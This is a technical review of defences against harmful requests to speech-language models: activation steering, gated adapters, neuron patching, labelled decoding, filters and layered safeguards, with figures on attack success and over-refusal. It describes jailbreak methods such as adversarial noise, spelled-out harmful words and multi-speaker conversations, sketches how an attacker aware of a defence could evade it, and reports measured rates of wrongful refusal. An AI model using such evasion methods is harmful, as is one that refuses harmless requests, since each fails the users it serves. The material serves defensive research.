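Suppose v is (4, 3, 1) and harmless requests differ from one another almost entirely in the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, 3, 1). With α at 0.1, the value Lin and colleagues used, the software adds (0, 0.3, 0.1) to each hidden state. It calculates a separate vector for each layer.

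The software adds the same vector to every request, including harmless ones. The protection therefore depends on the assumption that a harmless request's chance of refusal depends mainly on the directions in U, so adding a vector along other directions has little effect. Lin and colleagues present this as a mathematical intuition and support it only indirectly, by showing that the models distinguish harmful from harmless requests better with the removal step than without it.

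### Does steering spare harmless requests?

To measure this, Lin and colleagues use a balanced refusal rate. With R for the share of requests refused,

balanced rate = ½ [R(harmful) + 1 − R(harmless)]

On closely matched harmful and harmless questions, SARSteer raised this rate from 70.2% to 80.0% for Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% for Kimi-Audio. Scores on a general audio benchmark changed by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

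The balanced rate can improve even when over-refusal rises. Qwen2-Audio refused 22% of the harmless questions before steering. A model that refuses 80% of harmful questions and 20% of harmless ones has a balanced rate of 80%, as does one that refuses 95% and 35%. The refusal counts are also crude because they come from a list of phrases that includes the word "avoid", so a helpful answer that advises someone to avoid bleach counts as a refusal.

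Liao and colleagues, who developed AEGIS, tested SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio with a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. SARSteer raised over-refusal from 36.8% to 78.4%. With SARSteer, the model still gave unsafe answers to 27% of one set of attacks.

This test comes from a competing group, which had little reason to tune SARSteer carefully and calculated the method's vectors from different data. The group also got much worse results for other methods than their developers did. RRS, the method of Yang and colleagues, raised over-refusal by 11.3 points in this test but by less than one point in its developers' own test on the same model. Some of that gap probably comes from XSTest, which may be harder than the questions Yang and colleagues used. Even so, SARSteer's increase of 41.6 points is large enough that a developer should assume the method causes serious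 over-refusal until a test on the product's own requests shows otherwise.

Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate ranged from 2.8% to 34.4% depending on which of four refusal texts Lin and colleagues used. With a text listing several polite refusals, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers slightly more often than with no defence (16.4% against 15.6%). The developer therefore needs a set of test questions to choose the refusal text.

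SARSteer may be least useful for a model that never learned which requests to refuse. On the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which had no instruction tuning, it cut harmful answers from 62.8% to 15.2%, but the balanced rate only rose from 48.6% to 58.2%. A model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often scores 50%. Steering therefore made the base model refuse more often without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is discouraging for a decoder like the one in Granite Speech 4.1.

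### Switching on safety adapters only when needed

AEGIS tries to intervene only on risky requests, relying on signs of harm that Liao and colleagues' probes found in the middle layers. They had trained these probes to distinguish harmless recordings from harmful ones that had drawn unsafe answers. They also converted each layer's hidden state into word probabilities and added up the probabilities of words that typically open a refusal. That total stayed near zero, but it was almost certain to, since they had picked recordings that the model failed to refuse, so the real evidence comes from the probes.

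AEGIS turns this information into a switch. A small network, the gate, reads the hidden state at the end of the request in one middle layer and calculates a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, LoRA adapters in the later layers change the hidden states there:

h ← h + α · g · B(A(h))

A and B are thin trained matrices. The software raises α in steps until the output meets a preset refusal criterion. If the score stays below the threshold, the adapters remain off and the original model answers.

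Liao and colleagues train the gate and the adapters together and leave the original weights alone. The training loss is

L = L_LM + BCE(g, z) + 0.01g

L_LM is the ordinary loss on the target answer. The second term penalises a wrong risk score, where z is 1 for harmful recordings and 0 for harmless ones. The last term discourages the gate from opening unnecessarily. AEGIS is thus much closer to safety fine-tuning that can be switched off than to SARSteer. The developer still has to collect harmful and harmless recordings and write suitable answers.

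The tests covered six speech models and three sets of attack recordings, which included distorted audio, reworded and multilingual requests, and conversations that spread a harmful request across several speakers. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, but the models had trained on other examples from the same three sets. When Liao and colleagues left a set out of training and then tested on it, the average was 2.6%.

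That average includes a poor result for Voxtral, whose unsafe rate on two of the left-out sets fell only from 18.9% to 10.3% and from 22.8% to 13.2%. More than half of the attacks that had succeeded still worked, so a developer can't count on AEGIS to stop a kind of attack that was missing from its training data.

Over-refusal on XSTest rose by an average of 6.3 points when the training data included all three sets. Voxtral's rate more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%, and Gemma 4's nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%, although Liao and colleagues call the average increase marginal. In a test on Qwen2-Audio, the gate limited the increase to 5.3 points, compared with 21.9 for adapters that were always on, and protected about equally well.

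The gate may also have partly learned to associate noisy recordings or group conversations with danger, just as Foo and Lee's probe picked up on the wording of prompts. The harmful recordings contained distortions and several speakers, while the harmless training and test questions were synthesized from written prompts, so XSTest can't reveal this weakness. Before using AEGIS in a family home, a developer should test it on harmless recordings of several people talking at once.

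### Undoing adversarial noise

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) deals with a narrower threat, the same kind of calculated noise that adversarial training targets. The method compares the model's activations on clean and attacked versions of the same recordings, ranks neurons by how much their activations change, and intervenes on the most sensitive ones. Patching worked best. It replaces those neurons' activations with their values from the clean version. A real service receives only the attacked recording, so it would have to run a noise-removal program first and take the values from the result.

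These are the main results for Qwen2-Audio:

| Defence | Attacks that failed | Chat score out of 10 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
| Noise removal alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the encoder | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the decoder | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the decoder | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% |

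Patching the decoder stops nearly all the attacks and leaves the chat score intact, but the two results come from different set-ups. Djanibekov and colleagues measured protection by patching in activations from the original clean recording, which a real service wouldn't have. They measured usefulness with activations from recordings after noise removal, which is what a service would use. Noise removal is imperfect, so the protection figures are probably optimistic.

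Noise removal alone worked as well against these attacks as patching the decoder. Patching scored about half a point higher on chat quality, but the paper estimates that it triples the computation needed for inference, not counting noise removal. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, includes noise removal in the threefold figure. If a model normally takes 300 milliseconds to write its first sentence, as in the earlier streaming example, tripling that time would add 600 milliseconds of silence. MBZUAI suggests turning patching on when the risk is high, but that requires a way to detect the risk.

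SPIRIT also can't make a model refuse requests for bomb-making instructions if it already answers them when they're spoken plainly, because patching at best makes the model respond as it would to the clean recording. Restoring normal behaviour was enough for Qwen2-Audio because it refused all the clean harmful requests in this study.

### Judging the request before answering

CASA makes the model label each request as safe or unsafe before it answers. Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, reason that labelling first might make a model's answer reflect harm the model already detects, because every word of the answer depends on the label.

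CASA requires ordinary fine-tuning, so it belongs in this section only because of how the finished model works. The training data contained about 6,200 harmful questions with refusals and 10,000 harmless questions with helpful answers. All the questions were text, and every response started with the correct label. Kumar and colleagues used four A100 GPUs to train LoRA adapters and a small added network, with about 27 million trainable weights for the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni and 58 million for the seven-billion-parameter version.

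The small network that CASA adds compares the hidden states of the request with stored hidden states for a sentence that begins "UNSAFE: There is a malicious query embedded", and produces a score v between 0 and 1. During training, the software multiplies the model's raw score for the "unsafe" label by v and its raw score for the "safe" label by 1 − v. When the trained model answers a request, the software allows only these two labels in the first position and replaces their raw scores with v and 1 − v. Kumar and colleagues say that CASA needs no external classifier or auxiliary head, but in practice this network determines the label.

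They did test CASA on speech, using 176 harmful questions and Amazon's synthetic voices. Some questions were simply spoken. In others, the recording spelled out the harmful word letter by letter, and a written instruction asked the model to put the letters together and answer. The harmful-answer rates, without an extra safety prompt, were:

| Training | 3B, plain speech | 3B, spelled word | 7B, plain speech | 7B, spelled word |
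|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 81.3% | 11.9% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 0.6% | 71.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| CASA | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

On plain speech, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as CASA, so a developer worried only about plain requests gains little from the extra network. Surprisingly, training on written examples alone protected the model against spoken requests. This fits the results of Roh and colleagues for Qwen2.5-Omni, but in their tests text training didn't carry over to speech in the same way for Audio Flamingo 3, so CASA's written examples might not protect a model of that kind.

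CASA helps with the spelled words, mostly because of the added network. Without that network, the smaller model still labelled each request before answering but gave harmful answers to 61.9% of the spelled questions, so labelling first was apparently not enough to prevent them.

Kumar and colleagues tested usefulness on 100 written questions and an image benchmark. Human raters judged CASA's written answers at least as good as the original model's in most cases. But they did not test how the model treats harmless spoken questions, including ones that sound harmful. A gate trained on jailbreak questions and ordinary instructions could easily mislabel a question about killing weeds as harmful.

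### Costs and untested attacks

| Method | What the developer trains | Extra computation per request | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSteer | Nothing | One vector addition per layer and token | +41.6 points in a competitor's test |
| AEGIS | A gate and late-layer adapters | The gate, plus adapters and possibly repeated attempts for flagged requests | +6.3 points on average |
| SPIRIT | Nothing | About three times the normal amount | No test |
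| CASA | Adapters and a small scoring network | One extra token and one comparison with the stored sentence | No direct test on speech |

Only SPIRIT comes with an estimate of its overhead. The other entries in the third column follow from how the methods work, and a developer building a live assistant would have to measure the delays. SARSteer and CASA should be fast enough. The delay from AEGIS is harder to predict because it may need several tries to refuse a flagged request. However, a short delay before a refusal probably matters less than one before a useful answer.

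*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared five generation-time safety methods across seven text models and five types of attack. Each method failed in its own way, and the paper recommends choosing a defence based on the attacks one expects rather than its average score. The speech methods seem to differ in a similar way. SPIRIT is designed for calculated noise and does nothing about a plainly worded harmful request that the model would answer even without the noise, while AEGIS covers several kinds of attack but depends on having seen similar attacks before.

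None of the four papers tests an attacker who knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their attacker was already very capable because it could calculate noise from the model's own weights, but it did so against the undefended model. Someone who knew about SPIRIT could look for noise that survives the noise-removal program, and someone who knew about AEGIS could look for a recording that keeps the risk score low. These attacks may be difficult, but the published success rates don't measure them.

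The main results for AEGIS, SPIRIT and CASA also come only from their developers. SARSteer is the exception, but it did badly in an outside test of over-refusal. A developer with the model's weights can run the missing test by attacking a copy of the complete system, keeping the defence on while calculating the noise. A defence that works only when the attacker doesn't know about it offers little protection for an open model whose safeguards are also public.

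## Choosing between filters and trained-in refusals, or combining them

A short search found no study that tests a speech filter and speech safety fine-tuning on the same model with the same questions. The closest is a comparison that Liao and colleagues ran on Qwen2-Audio while testing AEGIS. They compared methods that require training, including RRS and one called OmniSteer, with a set-up that first transcribes the audio with Whisper. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on three sets of attack recordings:

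| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| RRS | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 points |
| OmniSteer | 12.2% | 17.0% | 43.0% | +0.8 points |
| Whisper transcription | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 points |

Transcription was by far the best of these on SACRED-Bench and the worst on JALMBench. Each SACRED-Bench recording is a conversation about something harmful, paired with an innocent-looking written question about what the speakers said. Once the conversation was in writing, the decoder's refusals apparently applied to it. Liao and colleagues don't explain the JALMBench result. Perhaps the transcripts helped the model correctly interpret requests it had misinterpreted from audio.

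A transcription step blocks nothing, so this doesn't show how a filter would have performed. Liao and colleagues also retrained RRS on their own data, which may not suit it as well as the question pairs its developers wrote for it.

Filters and fine-tuning can't be ranked by comparing results from separate papers, because filter papers mostly score labels and fine-tuning papers score the model's answers. For example, AudioGuard is tested on how many recordings it labels correctly, and RRS on how many harmful answers the model gives. If a filter misses a harmful request that the model then refuses, the label score falls but nobody gets a harmful answer. The papers also use different questions and judges. In the studies described earlier, Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate without any added defence ranged from 2% to 28%.

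The two options can also be almost the same thing technically. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, made a filter by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on about 10,000 recordings, most of them harmful. They published results for the model before and after this training:

| Recording | Qwen2.5-Omni | SALMONN-Guard |
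|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech overlapping harmless speech | 99.8% failures | 12.9% |
| Harmful sounds behind harmless speech | 100% failures | 5.2% |
| Conversation on a harmful subject | 87.0% failures | 14.1% |
| Harmless recordings | 1.25% false alarms | 0% |

In the first two rows, a failure means the model missed the harm when asked, for instance, whether a small child could listen to the recording. It doesn't mean the model gave harmful instructions. The training recordings also covered the same three kinds of attack as the test, although the researchers took the underlying requests from different sources.

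SALMONN-Guard refuses harmful requests itself and passes harmless ones to another model, so it matters little if the training made it worse at conversation. However, the developer has to run two large models. A fair comparison would train one copy of Qwen2.5-Omni both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones, put SALMONN-Guard in front of an unmodified copy, and test both systems on the same recordings.

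### An input filter on a text model

For text, at least, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) clearly measured what a filter adds to a model. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, they used Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question the developer writes, to block harmful requests before they reached Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small text model. They tested it on 720 harmful requests from AdvBench and the unsafe half of XSTest, and on 250 harmless requests from the safe half of XSTest.

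| Set-up | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Filter that blocks at a probability of 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Filter that blocks at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Filter plus a check of answers to doubtful requests | 5.6% | 4.0% |

At the 0.5 threshold, the filter prevented 510 of 527 answers to harmful requests but added 24 refusals of harmless requests. The higher threshold removed most of those extra refusals but let about 16 more harmful requests through. Choosing the threshold may therefore matter as much as choosing the filter.

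Checking the answers with Jev didn't help much. It blocked seven answers to harmful requests and six to harmless ones, and a single filter with a better threshold did slightly better overall. But Jev received only the answer. A filter like Granite Guardian, which also receives the question, might do better.

A speech product would probably not improve as much, mainly because the text model answered nearly three-quarters of the harmful requests. That model was apparently the base version of Qwen2.5, without instruction tuning. A speech model with an instruction-tuned decoder may refuse more than 90% of such requests, which leaves the filter much less to remove. The filter would still wrongly block about as many harmless requests.

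Jev also received the exact words, while a speech filter may receive a transcript with errors or fail to take a child's voice into account. The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the filter, the model answered 0.4% of the AdvBench requests but 7.5% of the harmful XSTest ones, and AdvBench supplied most of the 720 harmful requests. The safe XSTest questions sound alarming, so the filter would probably block fewer than 10.8% of ordinary requests.

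The figures are approximate. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any response without a refusal phrase as an answer, and when one of them read 40 such responses to harmful requests, 34 were harmful. They also used 60% of the requests to choose a threshold that would keep refusals of harmless requests under 10%, but the rate was 14% on the remaining requests.

Other filters can achieve far less. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a strict filter lowered the rate of harmful answers to malware requests only from about 48% to 38%. The test used 50 prompts and an unreliable judge, which labelled 42% of the answers to harmless prompts as harmful. Still, the finding suggests that Cognetti and Krishnamachari's result may not be typical.

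### How the options differ

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides defences into those that change the model's weights or internal representations and those that filter or clean its input. It names over-refusal as the main cost of changing the model. Jev's results show that filters have this cost too, so over-refusal doesn't settle the choice. Other differences are clearer:

| | Trained-in refusals | External filter |
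|---|---|---|
| What it can perceive | Whatever the encoder preserves and the training data covers | The transcript, the recording or the answer, depending on the design |
| Delay | None | Some, on every turn it checks |
| Changing the policy | New examples, training and tests | A new rule or threshold, and tests |
| Quality of the refusal | Can suit the question and the speaker | Usually a fixed message |
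| Other skills | Training may damage them | Unchanged, apart from blocked requests |
| Audit | Only the answers | A score for every request |
| If users hold the weights | They can retrain the model | They can leave the filter out |

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the delay with filters on both sides of the model as

L = T_in + T_model + T_out + 2T_net

where T_in and T_out are the times for checking the request and the answer, and T_net is the time for sending data to a filter on another machine. They cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various text filters. The formula assumes that every step waits for the one before it, so it overstates the delay in a voice system that checks later sentences while the first one plays.

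A developer also can't expect one filter to be best at safety, usability and speed. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared commercial services, small classifiers and filters based on language models, and none was best at all three. Some blocked harmless text because it resembled harmful text.

The quality of a refusal matters more in speech than the table suggests. One of the harmless questions that Jev blocked was "What is suicide?", even though Jev scored the text model's answer as harmless. Someone who asks this aloud may be writing an essay or may be in danger, and a fixed message suits neither. A well-trained model can respond to the question and perhaps to distress in the voice. A filter can provide some of this benefit if it flags risky-looking requests to the model instead of blocking them, but the outcome then depends on the model again.

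For audits, a filter has a real advantage. Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored one answer and a set of scores for each request, and from these they could calculate the result of any threshold without running the model again. A company with a log of scores can do the same after a complaint. If the refusals are trained in, every change of policy produces a new model, and the company has to generate all the answers again to find out what changed. (Keeping recordings of users' voices for such checks creates a privacy problem of its own.)

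### The argument for each, and the reply

One argument for filters is that they work no matter how poor the model's refusals are. With Jev, even a model that answered almost anything was fairly safe. Fine-tuning a model on harmless speech can weaken its trained-in refusals, but a filter keeps working. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) adds that filters are modular and easy to update, while training makes good behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

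Filters tend to catch the requests that the model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave 647 harmful written requests, each in several wordings, to Gemma 4 and to four text filters, with every filter set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests. Depending on the filter and the wording, the filters were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered. The largest gap was for Llama Guard 3, which in one wording caught 26% of the requests that the model refused and 4% of those it answered.

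Karne partly fixed this problem by fine-tuning another filter, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests in several wordings. The filter then caught 89% of the harmful requests the model answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged 9% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 0.4%. So a developer may have to collect training data even for a filter, and balance harmful and harmless examples much as in safety fine-tuning.

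The argument for trained-in refusals is that one model processes the recording once and uses the audio both to understand the request and to decide whether to answer. This requires no transcript and adds no delay. The model can also learn from the speaker's voice to treat a child's question about a drill differently from an adult's, which a transcript filter can't do.

There is little evidence that training speech-language models to refuse unsafe requests works in finished products. Microsoft trained Phi-4-Multimodal on audio safety data, and outside testers still got many unsafe answers from it. Trained-in refusals also take longer to update than filters. If users find a new way around the refusals, the developer can add a filter rule the same day, but retraining requires new recordings and another full test.

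Neither reply is a reason to reject filters or trained-in refusals altogether, and a developer who has the resources for both will want to combine them. The combination helps less the more often both fail on the same requests.

### What two layers add

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model would answer 20% of them without the filter. A harmful answer gets through only if both fail. If their errors are independent, this happens for 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful requests. If the model would answer every request that the filter misses, it happens for 10%.

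Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. With f for the filter's failure rate, m for the model's and ρ for the correlation between their failures,

both fail = fm + ρ√(f(1 − f) m(1 − m))

For these rates, that is 0.02 + 0.12ρ:

| Correlation | Both fail | Share of the model's harmful answers that the filter prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 90% |
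| 0.25 | 5% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.67 (the maximum for these rates) | 10% | 50% |

Even at the maximum correlation, the filter halves the number of harmful answers. But in that case the model's refusals add no protection beyond the filter, because the same 10% would get through if the model never refused.

A system that combines a filter with trained-in refusals rejects a harmless request if either one does. If the filter blocks 5% of harmless requests and the model refuses 4%, the combined system rejects 8.8% when the errors are independent, 9% when they never overlap and 5% when they overlap completely. Overlap therefore reduces false refusals, but on harmful requests it reduces the number caught. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the filter blocked 24 harmless requests and the model refused three others, for a total of 27 with no overlap.

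Their data also allow a check on the harmful side. The filter missed 22 of the 720 harmful requests, and the model alone answered 73.2% of the full set, so if the errors were independent, about 16 harmful requests would be answered. The actual number was 17. This is only weak evidence for layering, because the model answered so many requests that even complete overlap with the filter's errors would have raised the number only to 22. With a model that refuses most requests, the errors could coincide much more often than independence predicts.

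A large stack of safeguards can fail in ways that tests of its parts don't predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around a text model and attacked them both separately and together. The strongest was a filter that stopped nearly every attack. Without it, 57% of attacks succeeded against the other six combined, compared with the 47% predicted from their individual failures. With all seven, the system refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some of the safeguards rewrote the request or added instructions, which changed what the others received. A filter that only allows or blocks should cause fewer such problems, but the complete system still needs testing.

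### Why errors coincide in speech, and how to measure it

Misrecognition can make both safeguards fail when the filter misrecognizes a harmful request and the model recognizes it well enough to answer but not well enough to refuse. Noise, a strong accent or an unfamiliar language could cause both problems at once. Misrecognition does no harm if the filter and the model both mistake "bomb" for "balm".

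Suppose, for example, that half of the harmful requests come from quiet rooms, where the filter misses 1% and the model answers 5%. The other half come from noisy places, where the rates are 19% and 35%. The averages are again 10% and 20%. Even if the errors are independent within each setting, the filter and the model both fail on 0.05% of the quiet requests and 6.65% of the noisy ones, or about 3.4% overall. The product of the averages is only 2%, which is too low because noise raises both error rates.

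The filter and the model can also fail together for reasons other than sound quality. The developer may have trained both on the same safety data, so neither has seen the topics that data omits. The filter may come from the same model family as the model it protects, as it would if SALMONN-Guard protected Qwen2.5-Omni. Karne found that softer wording made both the model and the filters treat a request as less harmful. When the harm depends on a child's voice, a transcript filter always misses it and most models nearly always do, so using both gives little more protection than using one.

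A developer can measure the overlap by playing every harmful test recording to the filter and to the model separately, with the filter switched off for the model's test. Suppose that, of 1,000 recordings, the filter misses 100, the model answers 200 harmfully, and 60 are in both groups. The filter catches 90% of all the recordings but only 140, or 70%, of the 200 that the model answers harmfully. The correlation between filter misses and harmful answers is (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.12, or about 0.33.

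That 70% is the figure to use when comparing filters, and Karne recommends reporting it alongside the usual scores. He took eight answers to each request and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. Speech developers should do the same if their product generates answers with some randomness.

The developer should also calculate the overlap separately for each accent, language and noise level, because a single average can hide a group of users for whom both layers fail. Some overlap will remain, since some requests are easier to get answered than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, these differences between requests explained about 71% of the association between safeguards other than the strong filter, but only 34% for a model that refused more.

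A developer can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that fail for different reasons. A filter that checks the answer is a good candidate because it still works when the model misrecognizes the request. If the filter has to check the request, its recognizer should come from a different family than the model's encoder, and its training data from a different source.

The developer can also train the model to work with its filter. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) fine-tuned text models to avoid answers close to the filter's threshold, where the filter is most likely to misjudge them. Combining the filter's score with a measure of answer quality improved both helpfulness and safety in most set-ups. This is untested for speech, and the model may learn the filter's mistakes along with its good judgments. Measuring how much their mistakes overlap before and after training would show whether it has.

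### A transcription tool

A tool that only transcribes should need neither safety fine-tuning nor a filter that blocks. Its users may include journalists, courts and people who have received threats, and training the model to refuse vile recordings would make it worse at transcription.

The developer needs to check that the model only transcribes. For a first test, the developer can play it a few hundred spoken questions, both harmless and harmful, and count how often it answers one. If it does so more than rarely, further training on transcription is a better fix than training on refusals. If the product sends transcripts to a language model for summaries or answers, the filter belongs at that step, where it can check text.

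### A hosted voice assistant

A company that runs an assistant on its own servers has the most to gain from combining filters with trained-in refusals, because it can log, test and update every part of the system. If it buys access to someone else's model, it can only add filters. If it has the weights, it should start from an instruction-tuned decoder, train in the refusals that depend on the voice, and filter the answer sentence by sentence, which adds little delay.

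Once a model has been trained to refuse, whether a broad filter is worth adding depends on how many harmful requests the model still answers. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the trained model answers 3% of the harmful ones. A filter that catches 60% of those and blocks another 1% of the harmless requests would prevent about 1.8 harmful answers a day and block 99 harmless requests, or 55 for each harmful answer prevented.

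That trade-off is reasonable if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but not if they would be rude jokes. The company should therefore set a strict filter threshold for the few most serious kinds of harm and leave milder ones to the model's own refusals, which can be more tactful. It can add temporary filter rules for newly discovered weaknesses, then replace those rules with training examples in the next version.

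### A model that runs on the device

On a phone or smart speaker, a filter uses memory and battery power that the model also needs. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording on a graphics card, and SALMONN-Guard is a model with seven billion parameters. Trained-in refusals add no memory use or running time, so they should be the first choice on these devices.

A probe on the model's activations could add a second layer with little extra computation. Khatri and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.1 8B, the text model inside Ultravox. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of the model's total, and ran in under a millisecond. Its F1 score for detecting harm was 99% on plainly worded requests and about 83% on two other sets. Those results are for text, and the researchers trained the probe on examples from the same sets, which gives it an advantage in comparisons with ready-made filters.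 The developer would have to retrain it on speech, and probably again whenever the model changes.

Updates and audits are also harder on a device. Some users will run an old version for years, and the company may never receive logs, particularly if it markets the product as private. The company therefore needs to test more before release than it would for a hosted service, including with the accents and background noise of real homes.

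### An open-weight release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter the developer recommends. This requires no skill, and many people will do it because it's easier. Trained-in refusals are part of the weights, so they protect everyone who uses the model unmodified. They should therefore be the main protection in an open release. A base decoder with a recommended filter, as in Granite Speech 4.1, is weak protection for anything beyond transcription.

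Users can also train the refusals away, sometimes by accident. Before release, the developer should fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary harmless speech and repeat the harmful requests. If the copy refuses far fewer of them, the developer should warn users in the documentation to rerun the safety test after their own training. The developer can make this easier by publishing a small set of harmless and harmful test recordings.

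Publishing a filter alongside the model is still worthwhile for businesses that want one. They need to know which languages it covers, what threshold the developer used, how many harmless requests it blocked and how many of the model's own harmful answers it prevented. A determined user can remove both the filter and the trained-in refusals, so a developer deciding whether to release the weights should assume that some people will run the model with neither.
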